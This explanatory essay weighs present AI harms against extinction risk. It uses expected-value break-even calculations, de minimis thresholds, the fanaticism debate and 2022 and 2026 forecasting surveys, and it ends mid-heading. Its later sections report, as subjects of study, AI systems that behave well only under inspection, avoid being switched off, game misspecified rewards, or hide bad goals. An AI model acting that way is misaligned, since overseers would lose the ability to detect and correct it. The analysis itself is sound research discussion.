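# Three reasons for putting present AI harms before extinction risk: low probability, unknown probability and justice

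## What are the three reasons for putting present AI harms first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people, and some researchers believe it could eventually kill everyone. Governments and charitable funders have limited money, staff and legislative time, so they must decide how much to give to each problem. Many people think present harms should come first. Some argue that extinction is improbable, some that nobody can estimate its probability, and some that the people AI already harms have a stronger moral claim to help.

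The disagreement became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who work on the dangers of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and overlooked harms the industry was already causing (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, 2024).

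Public bodies face a similar choice when they set a remit or write a law. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the Institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other schemes in the department would handle. It would study "the most serious risks", by which Kyle mostly meant weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, though the letter ends with the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned".

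Kyle kept some present harms in the Institute's remit but removed bias, which matters a great deal to people who argue from justice. The Institute gained a team on criminal misuse, and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse among its subjects. Neither document mentions extinction.

Legislators can also set the two problems against each other without meaning to. In June 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes software for sorting job applications and scoring credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm DLA Piper noted that the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots,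 stayed in place, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the EU's AI Office would still take up its full enforcement role in August 2026. Some protections for job applicants and borrowers will therefore start sixteen months after full supervision of the largest models. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Reading it as a vote for extinction risk over present harms would be a stretch, because the stated purpose was to spare companies legal uncertainty and the same package bans apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

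In Washington the trade-off was more explicit. In September 2026 senators were drafting a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the final wording covered state laws against present harms, the people those laws protect would lose that protection. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had earlier made the opposite choice, cancelling a drafting session before the summer recess to concentrate on child safety. By the end of September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Legislators can work on both. On a single Wednesday, one Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue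 developers and another published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Present harms, catastrophe and extinction

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause. They include wrongful arrests, wrongly refused benefits, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and the exploitation of data workers, who label and filter the material companies use to train AI. Counts exist for a few of these. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after facial-recognition software matched them to a suspect. The true number is probably higher, because a case is counted only if somebody discovers that the software played a part.

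Some graver cases come from war. The journalist Branko Marcetic's Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) describes an American attack that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Marcetic writes that military staff had cut target selection from hours to a few minutes by feeding intelligence into Maven, an AI tool from Palantir, and had wrongly assumed that it would catch any errors. It is hard to tell how much the software is to blame, because people decided to rely on it. Marcetic also reports that 95 per cent of college students use AI for their assignments, but that is a count of users, some of whom may not have been harmed.

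The best-known evidence of bias is older. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) still relies on a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. COMPAS disproportionately misclassified Black defendants as high-risk and underestimated the risk among white defendants. The paper also cites a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on its past hiring and later abandoned because it had learned to mark down applicants from women's colleges.

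Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. Forecasters often ask about a less extreme catastrophe, which the main forecasting studies define as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is more than 800 million people at the present world population. The survivors could still rebuild, so a forecast of catastrophe cannot be used as a forecast of extinction.

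### What "first" can mean

Putting present harms first could mean giving them all of the resources, a larger share than extinction risk receives, or only the next dollar. A person can believe that the world should spend more on extinction risk than on present harms and still give the next dollar to present harms, because other donors have already funded the most useful work on extinction risk. It is just as coherent to believe that present harms should receive more overall and give the next dollar to extinction risk.

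A grant-maker at Humanity AI, an initiative meant to give people a stake in the future of AI, could spend every dollar on present harms without holding any view about how the rest of the world's money should go. According to the MacArthur Foundation, ten American foundations have promised the initiative $500 million over five years. Its first grants came to $18 million, for such things as public education about AI and journalism that holds companies to account. A national legislature has less of this freedom because no other body will pass its laws.

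### The three arguments

The first argument, the probabilistic ground, relies on expected value. To find the expected value of a choice, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

1. The probability that AI will cause human extinction is low. (A premise about the world.)
2. At so low a probability, a given sum of money does more expected good against present harms than against extinction risk. (About the world.)
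3. Funders and governments should use their resources where they do the most expected good. (About morality.)

Therefore present harms come first.

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, defended a version of this in 2016. According to *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020), he used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon and so did not see it as a threat to humanity. A 2016 survey is poor evidence about the AI of 2026, but the view has persisted. Bristow and colleagues describe AI ethics researchers as generally regarding uncontrollable AI as a negligible possibility for the foreseeable future. The conclusion does not follow from premise 1 without premise 2, because a small chance of an enormous loss can still be worth a lot of money to avoid. People who put extinction first can accept premise 3, and many do.

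The second argument is the epistemic ground.

1. Nobody can give a trustworthy estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. (About knowledge.)
2. Investigators can establish that present harms occur and whom they hurt. (About knowledge.)
3. Policy should give weight to harms that investigators can establish, and none to a risk whose probability nobody can estimate. (About morality.)

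Therefore present harms come first.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, had said something close to this years earlier, comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's complaint was partly that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet. That is a separate doubt, because people may know how to reduce a risk even if they can't estimate it. Premise 3 is a rule for making decisions. It is a moral claim because it concerns what governments ought to do, and no discovery about AI could establish it. It is also more demanding than it may look, since a government that gives a risk no weight spends nothing on it.

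The third is the justice ground.

1. Present harms fall most heavily on people who are already poor, excluded or discriminated against. (About the world.)
2. Those people have a stronger moral claim to help than anyone has to a reduction in extinction risk, whatever the probability of extinction. (About morality.)
3. Funders and governments should put the stronger claim first. (About morality.)

Therefore present harms come first.

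Karthikeyan and Boudourides argue in this way for attending to documented harms, which they say are concentrated among marginalised groups, before speculative ones. But their opponents are philosophers who write about rights for robots. They write that ethical debate "cannot credibly prioritize the rights of hypothetical machines" while systems in use undermine the rights of humans. Using the argument against extinction risk means replacing the machines with people, which makes it harder to win because nobody doubts that people have moral standing. Premise 2 also leaves the word "stronger" undefined. It could mean that society must meet these claims in full before it spends anything on extinction risk, or only that they count for somewhat more.

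All three arguments include a premise about morality, so none follows from facts about AI alone. A convincing forecast of a high risk would defeat the probabilistic argument, and a reliable forecasting method would defeat the epistemic one, even if it gave a low probability. Neither would change the mind of someone who accepts the second premise of the justice argument.

People who hold any of these views often add the distraction claim, that attention to extinction risk takes attention or money away from present harms. Marcetic makes this claim in Jacobin, complaining of a fixation on future superintelligence. The claim is about cause and effect, and does not by itself settle which problem deserves the attention.

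### The "near-term" and "long-term" labels

Writers on AI have usually described the dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that authors used the two labels inconsistently, sometimes within a single definition, and that the labels ran together four separate matters:

- Capabilities: whether to study the AI systems of today or much more advanced ones.
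- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to study problems that researchers understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or to favour the very large ones.

Each dimension is a matter of degree. The first two, capabilities and impacts, concern time, while Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as motives for choosing a subject. An issue can also involve present capabilities but long-term impacts. For example, an unfair algorithm now in use might entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such issues because they fit neither the "near-term" nor the "long-term" label.

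An incident from the spring of 2026 fits the labels even less well. According to a CNN report cited by Marcetic, an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship, and the chatbot invented a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft had taken off to support a boarding before officials noticed the error and called the operation off. Nobody was hurt, so it was hardly a present harm in the usual sense. The technology was already in ordinary use and was nothing like superintelligence, yet the error could have led to war between two nuclear powers.

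The labels also led people to argue about different questions. Etzioni used a survey about when superhuman AI would arrive to challenge the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had made the best-known case that such AI could destroy humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now.

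Only one of the three arguments closely matches any of the four dimensions. The epistemic argument is a view about certainty. The probabilistic argument is different, since a person can be quite sure that a risk is small or have no idea whether it is large. The justice argument is not among the four dimensions, but Prunkl and Whittlestone go on to discuss it as a separate moral disagreement. They say that someone who believes in helping the worst off first will probably choose to work on fairness and social justice, whatever that person thinks about the tension between certain problems and extreme ones. Four years later, Bristow and colleagues also separate the dispute over how likely uncontrollable AI is from a dispute over values that would remain if everyone agreed on the likelihood.

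### A funder with one budget

To compare the three arguments, suppose a funder can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A pays for audits of automated welfare and policing systems, and for legal aid and redress for people those systems have harmed. Assume it does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths.

Programme B lowers extinction risk by the same small proportion, whatever the size of the risk. It therefore achieves more if the risk is larger, and nothing if there is no risk.

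These numbers don't come from a real programme. Nobody has shown that a scheme of audits and legal aid is worth 1,000 lives, or measured the share of extinction risk that a grant can remove. The choice is also only about where one more budget should go, which is the "next dollar" sense of "first", and not about how a whole society should divide its spending.

Someone who holds the probabilistic ground will accept the set-up and expect A to win, because the risk B addresses is so small. On the epistemic ground, the funder has no usable figure for B and should leave extinction out of the decision. A defender of the justice ground may object earlier, when the example converts A's benefits into lives saved. A man whom the police jailed because of a false match has a right to compensation, and on this view his right does not depend on how many wrongful arrests count as equal to one life saved.

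## How low would the risk have to be to justify putting present harms first?

A low risk of extinction is not enough for programme A to win, because three other numbers also affect the result. Programme A does more expected good than programme B if

A > p × N × f

where A is the number of deaths that programme A prevents, p is the probability that AI causes human extinction, N is the number of people alive, and f is the fraction of the risk that B removes. The right-hand side is the number of deaths B prevents in expectation. If p were 1% and B removed a thousandth of the risk, B would lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is worth 82,000 lives, and A's 1,000 would lose easily.

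The two sides are equal when p = A ÷ (N × f), which is the break-even probability. With A at 1,000 and N at 8.2 billion, this probability depends only on f.

| Share of the risk that B removes (f) | Break-even probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.0012% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.012% |
| One in 100,000 | 1.2% |
| One in 1 million | 12% |
| One in 10 million | None: A wins even if extinction is otherwise certain |

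Two funders can agree that the risk from AI is 0.1% and still choose differently because they disagree about how much of it B removes. Suppose the first thinks B removes a thousandth of the risk, which would prevent 8,200 deaths in expectation, and so chooses B. The second thinks B removes a hundred-thousandth, which would prevent only 82, and so chooses A.

Dividing f by a hundred has the same effect as dividing p by a hundred, so doubts about whether anything useful can be done matter as much as doubts about the risk. Andrew Ng's complaint that nobody could yet do useful work on advanced AI was a claim about f. If he was right, it favoured A even at a high probability of extinction.

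A badly chosen programme could make f negative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right and B paid for a campaign for such restrictions, A would be the better choice at any value of p. Their objection doesn't apply to everything B might fund, since they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

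The value of f also depends on what other funders have already done. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives an example about engineered germs. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that such a germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size destroys humanity's future. The overall risk is then 1%. Halving either chance alone removes half a percentage point, but if another funder has already halved the first, the same effort spent halving the second removes only a quarter of a point.

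The other inputs probably matter less than f, which could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. N is somewhat too high if extinction would come decades from now, because many people alive today would already have died of other causes, but correcting for this might change the answer by a factor of two or three. A funder who gives extra weight to the worst off can multiply A by that weight. A funder with only a range for p can check whether the whole range is above or below the break-even value.

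### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies

American government agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. They estimate how much people will pay to make their own death slightly less likely, mostly from the extra wages that employers pay for dangerous work, and use this to calculate the value of saving one life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and the bottom of its range was about $7 million.

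Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher bar than the 10% of humanity in the main forecasting studies. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then value the benefit to Americans:

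1. If a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, each American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Agencies count future benefits for less than present ones. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

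The benefits exceed the costs even though the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. The result also depends very little on future generations, because about 80% of the years of life saved, worth some $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

The assumed cut of 0.1 points is the weakest part, because it isn't derived from evidence about the measures. Shulman and Thornley instead ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what is known about ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. With their cautious prices, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it would not break even if the true cut were half the assumed one. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which is about eight times the break-even level.

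The size of the risk also matters, because no package can remove more risk than there is. The figure used here comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates for the three dangers combine to at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% a decade. If the true figure for the decade were a tenth of that, the package would have to remove a third of the risk to break even. Ord's estimate for AI, 10% over a century, covers not only extinction but any disaster that permanently destroys humanity's potential, and some of those could leave most people alive.

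The AI part of the package is much cheaper than the rest. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for research on AI safety and governance. On their cautious valuations, that spending would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

Someone who wants to put present harms first can accept all of this. A programme passes a cost-benefit test if its benefits exceed its costs, so A and B can both pass, and a government that followed the test would fund both. A funder with one budget has to compare what the two programmes achieve for the same money, and Shulman and Thornley do not attempt that comparison. They do make it harder to dismiss B as something only people with unusual views about the far future would fund.

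### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If the funder counts a future population a thousand times as large as the present one, every break-even probability in the table falls by a factor of about a thousand. When f is one in 1,000, the break-even probability falls from 0.012% to about one in 8 million.

Nick Bostrom used far larger numbers. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) reports his 2013 estimate that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10^32 human lives of a hundred years each, or 10^52 similar lives as computer simulations. He gave the larger figure only a 1% chance of being correct, but still concluded that lowering the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Multiplying his numbers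 gives about 10^30 lives, which is much more than that. On these figures, no published forecast would be low enough to favour programme A.

Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which only 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than it is today. Because the answers changed so much with the wording of the question, they give a funder little guidance.

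Philosophers disagree as well. On one view, the value of a world is the total well-being of everyone in it, so adding good lives always makes it better. On another, its value is the average well-being. Tarsney and Thomas give an example with 10 billion people who each have a well-being of 1. A government could raise them all to 2 or add new people at 1.5. Adding people gives the higher total if there are enough of them, but helping the existing people always gives the higher average, because newcomers at 1.5 can't raise the average to 2.

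Tarsney and Thomas argue that using the average does less to avoid Bostrom's conclusion than it seems to, because the average has to include everyone our choices don't affect, including past humans and perhaps the vast number of animals that have ever lived. With so many lives included, even a big improvement for the present generation barely changes the average. Ranking outcomes by their average then comes close to ranking them by a sum in which each life counts for the amount by which it is better than the average of those unaffected lives. Preventing extinction becomes very important again if future lives would be better than that average. Their argument doesn't apply to a funder who counts only people already alive.

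Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend more on reducing catastrophic risk, but they object to Bostrom's kind of reasoning on political grounds. They say it "overshoots", because a government that accepted it would have reason to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and train people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilisation, all for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would not tolerate this for long. The objection has less force for a private foundation, which doesn't face voters.

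### Ignoring very small probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor compare reasoning like Bostrom's to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any finite loss. They also accept that the case for acting does not depend on the far future. With billions of lives at stake, they write, even a 1% risk would mean governments should raise spending by orders of magnitude and consider stopping AI development. They avoid that conclusion on epistemic grounds, by denying that anyone has a sound basis for the 1% estimate.

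A defender of the probabilistic ground can instead reply that some probabilities are so small that a decision-maker should treat them as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton (2019) defends this rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Monton argues that people who always maximise expected value will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death because they keep paying for tiny chances of huge rewards. On this view, programme B is worth nothing if p is below the threshold, so the funder doesn't need to know f or count future generations.

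Regulators use similar rules, known as de minimis thresholds. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) collects American examples. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to consider stricter limits on any cancer-causing pollutant that adds more than one in a million to the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk. The Food and Drug Administration applies the same figure to some food additives. The workplace safety regulator does not regulate a carcinogen if the added lifetime risk to a worker is well below one in 1,000. Army engineers have designed many levees to hold back the "100-year flood", which a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year.

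Adler doubts that these thresholds have a moral basis. Calculating expected value already gives unlikely outcomes less weight, and an ideal decision-maker would have no reason to let that weight drop suddenly below some probability. But real regulators have limited time, and a threshold may save them from studying trivial risks. Adler thinks this could justify some thresholds but says that nobody has worked out which. Saving time is a better reason for ignoring one of thousands of food additives than for ignoring a threat to everyone alive.

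Smith proposes a different test in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), which allows a risk to be ignored if its outcome would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever its probability. Lundgren and Stefánsson reject this version too in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023). Even if the test worked, a low forecast would not be enough to dismiss extinction risk, because someone would have to show that extinction would be abnormal in the right sense.

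### The price of a threshold

The case for some kind of threshold is strongest in examples like this one from Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*. A donor has $2,000. One charity would use it to buy bednets and certainly save one person from malaria. The other does speculative physics with a minute chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Maximising expected value means giving the money to the physicists and almost certainly letting someone die for nothing. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any certain benefit is worth giving up for any chance, however small, of a large enough benefit.

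Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, citing a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that rejecting fanaticism is also harder than it looks. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years, with the probability multiplied by 0.999 again, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the prize by ten for a trivial increase in risk. After 50,000 swaps, the man holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

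The man can respond in three ways, and Beckstead and Thomas think each has a serious drawback. He can accept every swap, which is fanaticism (they call it recklessness). He can refuse one of them, and so turn down an unlimited improvement to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or he can deny that if one option is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

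Ignoring chances below a threshold produces odd results close to it. Suppose someone ignores every chance below one in 100,000. He will still give up any certain benefit, however large, for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a big enough one, which is hardly less fanatical than doing so for a chance just below the threshold. But he will refuse to swap a chance of saving one life just above the threshold for a chance just below it of saving any number of lives. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to similarly fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

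Accepting fanaticism also has an unwelcome consequence. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward, as in Pascal's wager.

### Small risks that add up

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide it up. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes this objection to ignoring even extremely remote possibilities. For example, an analyst could divide a 0.4% risk of extinction from AI into 5,000 separate, equally likely scenarios, each with a probability of 0.8 in a million. If the threshold is one in a million, every scenario falls below it, and someone who checks them one at a time will ignore the whole 0.4%.

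The same thing happens when a small risk falls on many people. If a food additive gave each of 330 million Americans a one-in-two-million chance of fatal cancer, nobody's risk would reach one in a million, yet about 165 people would die on average. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a threshold either leads people to ignore things as serious as "the sure death of a person" or is one that ordinary people with limited information can't apply.

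A defender can answer that a decision-maker should add up related risks before comparing them with the threshold. That seems sensible, but someone then has to decide which risks are related. Extinction from AI could count as one risk, as part of the total risk of extinction from every cause, or as a collection of separate accidents and attacks. A broader category is less likely to fall below the threshold.

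### Whether published estimates are low enough to ignore

Most published estimates of extinction risk are far above the thresholds that regulators use for cancer. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction would kill nearly everyone, so 0.38% is also roughly the risk to any one person who would otherwise live that long. That is 3,800 times the Environmental Protection Agency's threshold of one in a million.

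The probabilities in the debate about fanaticism are much smaller still. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives 10^-20 as an example of a probability people are tempted to disregard. It accepts that wearing a seat belt against dangers of around one in a million is not fanatical, but denies that this would justify any sacrifice at all for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit.

Some forecasters may have lower numbers in mind. In the same tournament, at least a quarter of superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to distinguish on a chart. Anyone who uses a threshold has to defend a figure of that kind. Calling the risk "low" is not enough, because in everyday use that could easily mean 1%. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives another reason to treat very improbable outcomes as impossible, that the evidence is usually too coarse to give them a definite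 probability. That reason concerns what people can know, so it belongs with the epistemic ground.

A funder could accept the forecasts and still get the relevant probability below one in a million by applying the threshold to the difference that programme B makes instead of to the risk itself. Many of the regulatory tests that Adler describes similarly compare a person's risk with and without exposure to a chemical. If p is 0.38% and B removes a hundred-thousandth of it, B lowers the probability of extinction by about one in 26 million.

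In that case the funder doesn't need a threshold, because B prevents about 31 deaths in expectation and A is already the better choice. The rule changes the decision only when B lowers the probability of extinction by between one in 8.2 million, where the two programmes are equally good, and one in a million. Within that range B would prevent up to 8,200 deaths in expectation, but the funder would have to count it as worth nothing. The rule also makes the decision depend on the size of each grant. A hundred grants that each lowered the risk by one in 2 million could together lower it by one in 20,000, but a funder who judged them separately would reject them all.

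## What is the evidence that the risk is low?

People who think extinction from AI is unlikely mostly rely on a few arguments about how the technology will develop and behave.

### Gradual development with countermeasures

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and longtime former chief AI scientist at Meta, expects no sudden leap to superhuman AI. He thinks engineers will first build systems about as clever as a rat or a cat, then cleverer ones, correcting the faults of each before building the next. He compares this to jet engines, which engineers made very safe through decades of refinement. If someone does build a dangerous system, he expects others to have defensive systems at least as capable.

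For this to work, faults have to show up while they are still small, and companies and governments have to act on them. Many forecasters expect faults to show up this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Some respondents doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

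The median expert also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The order did not count towards the forecast because the models were already public, but it suggests that a government can act quickly against a particular model.

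The best reply to LeCun is that engineers can fix only the faults they notice. Unlike a cracked jet engine, an AI system with bad goals might behave better during an inspection if it could tell that engineers would otherwise retrain it. Engineers also have to keep up with AI progress, and optimists and pessimists in the survey agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Countermeasures may still work, but LeCun's argument depends on the speed of progress and the quality of testing, so anyone who accepted it in 2022 has reason to reconsider it.

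### Whether AI systems would seek power

Many arguments for extinction risk start from instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all seek them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
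2. They will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, whose goals are the ones people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned agents that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans.
5. This problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss would be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

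Thorstad disputes the reasons people give for steps 3 and 4. He grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that an agent will therefore pursue it whatever the consequences. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith's argument depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

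One defence of that claim appeals to mistakes in training. Designers may reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent may also learn the wrong goal from the right rewards. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these systems were very simple, and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, a chatbot OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine it was superintelligent and its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

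Another defence is mathematical. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and each state is equally likely to carry the highest reward. The agent does better by staying on in nine cases out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021. If one choice leaves an agent with more options than another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the first choice as the second.

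Thorstad makes three objections to using this as evidence of danger:

- An agent that avoids being switched off has not thereby tried to take over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also grab resources at others' expense, but they do not prove it.
- Designers could replace the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there, which would make the danger easy to fix. If a sensible agent would instead treat all that sheep-counting as one option, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour from the start.
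- The number of bad options says little about how likely an agent is to want one. A man who meets an old woman at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four are crimes, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one.

The third objection seems the most damaging, because training does not pick an agent's values by shuffling them at random.

A defender of Carlsmith can reasonably reply to the chatbot test that GPT-4o's answer shows it could identify what a decent person would say, and that a system with hidden bad goals would give the same answer. Thorstad accepts that such a system "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans". The defender can also say that Thorstad demands too much of the argument. Step 4 requires only that some misaligned agents seek power, and one might be enough if it were capable enough. Sceptics would probably answer,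 as LeCun does, that a single rogue system would face many well-behaved ones.

Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments for power-seeking fail, not that the risk is low. Anyone who thought the risk was high because of those arguments should lower their estimate, but Thorstad doesn't suggest a new one. The paper also doesn't cover dangers that are independent of AI systems' goals, such as people using AI to design a pathogen.

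### The difficulty of killing everyone

A simpler argument is that humans are hard to wipe out. Many participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made this point. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to tribes that need nothing from the outside world. A hostile AI would have little reason to use resources to hunt them down.

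People who worry about AI reply that humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, often without meaning to. An AI that covered the land with factories or changed the atmosphere could likewise drive humans to extinction without hunting them.

Even if the argument shows that extinction is unlikely, it gives no reason to lower the probability of a lesser catastrophe. An AI disaster that killed half of humanity would be consistent with the sceptics' conclusion. For a funder who counts only the lives of people now living, preventing that disaster would still be worth half as much as preventing extinction.

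### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and wrote up their reasons. The organisers paid those who persuaded others. They could not pay people for being right about 2100, so for long-run questions they rewarded participants for accurately predicting the others' answers.

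In this tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. At 0.38%, the funder's programme B still does better than programme A if B removes at least about one part in 31,000 of the risk. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe caused by AI was 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction.

Neither group was a neutral sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it report that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore come from who signed up. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody knows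 whether their skill carries over to questions about 2100.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk from every source. Their accuracy could be a sign of good judgement, or it could mean that superforecasters, a fairly small community, know one another's opinions.

Members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. Practised forecasters are probably less easily swayed by wording, but a shift that large is one reason to doubt whether such numbers mean anything.

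### Sceptics and worried experts argue for eight weeks

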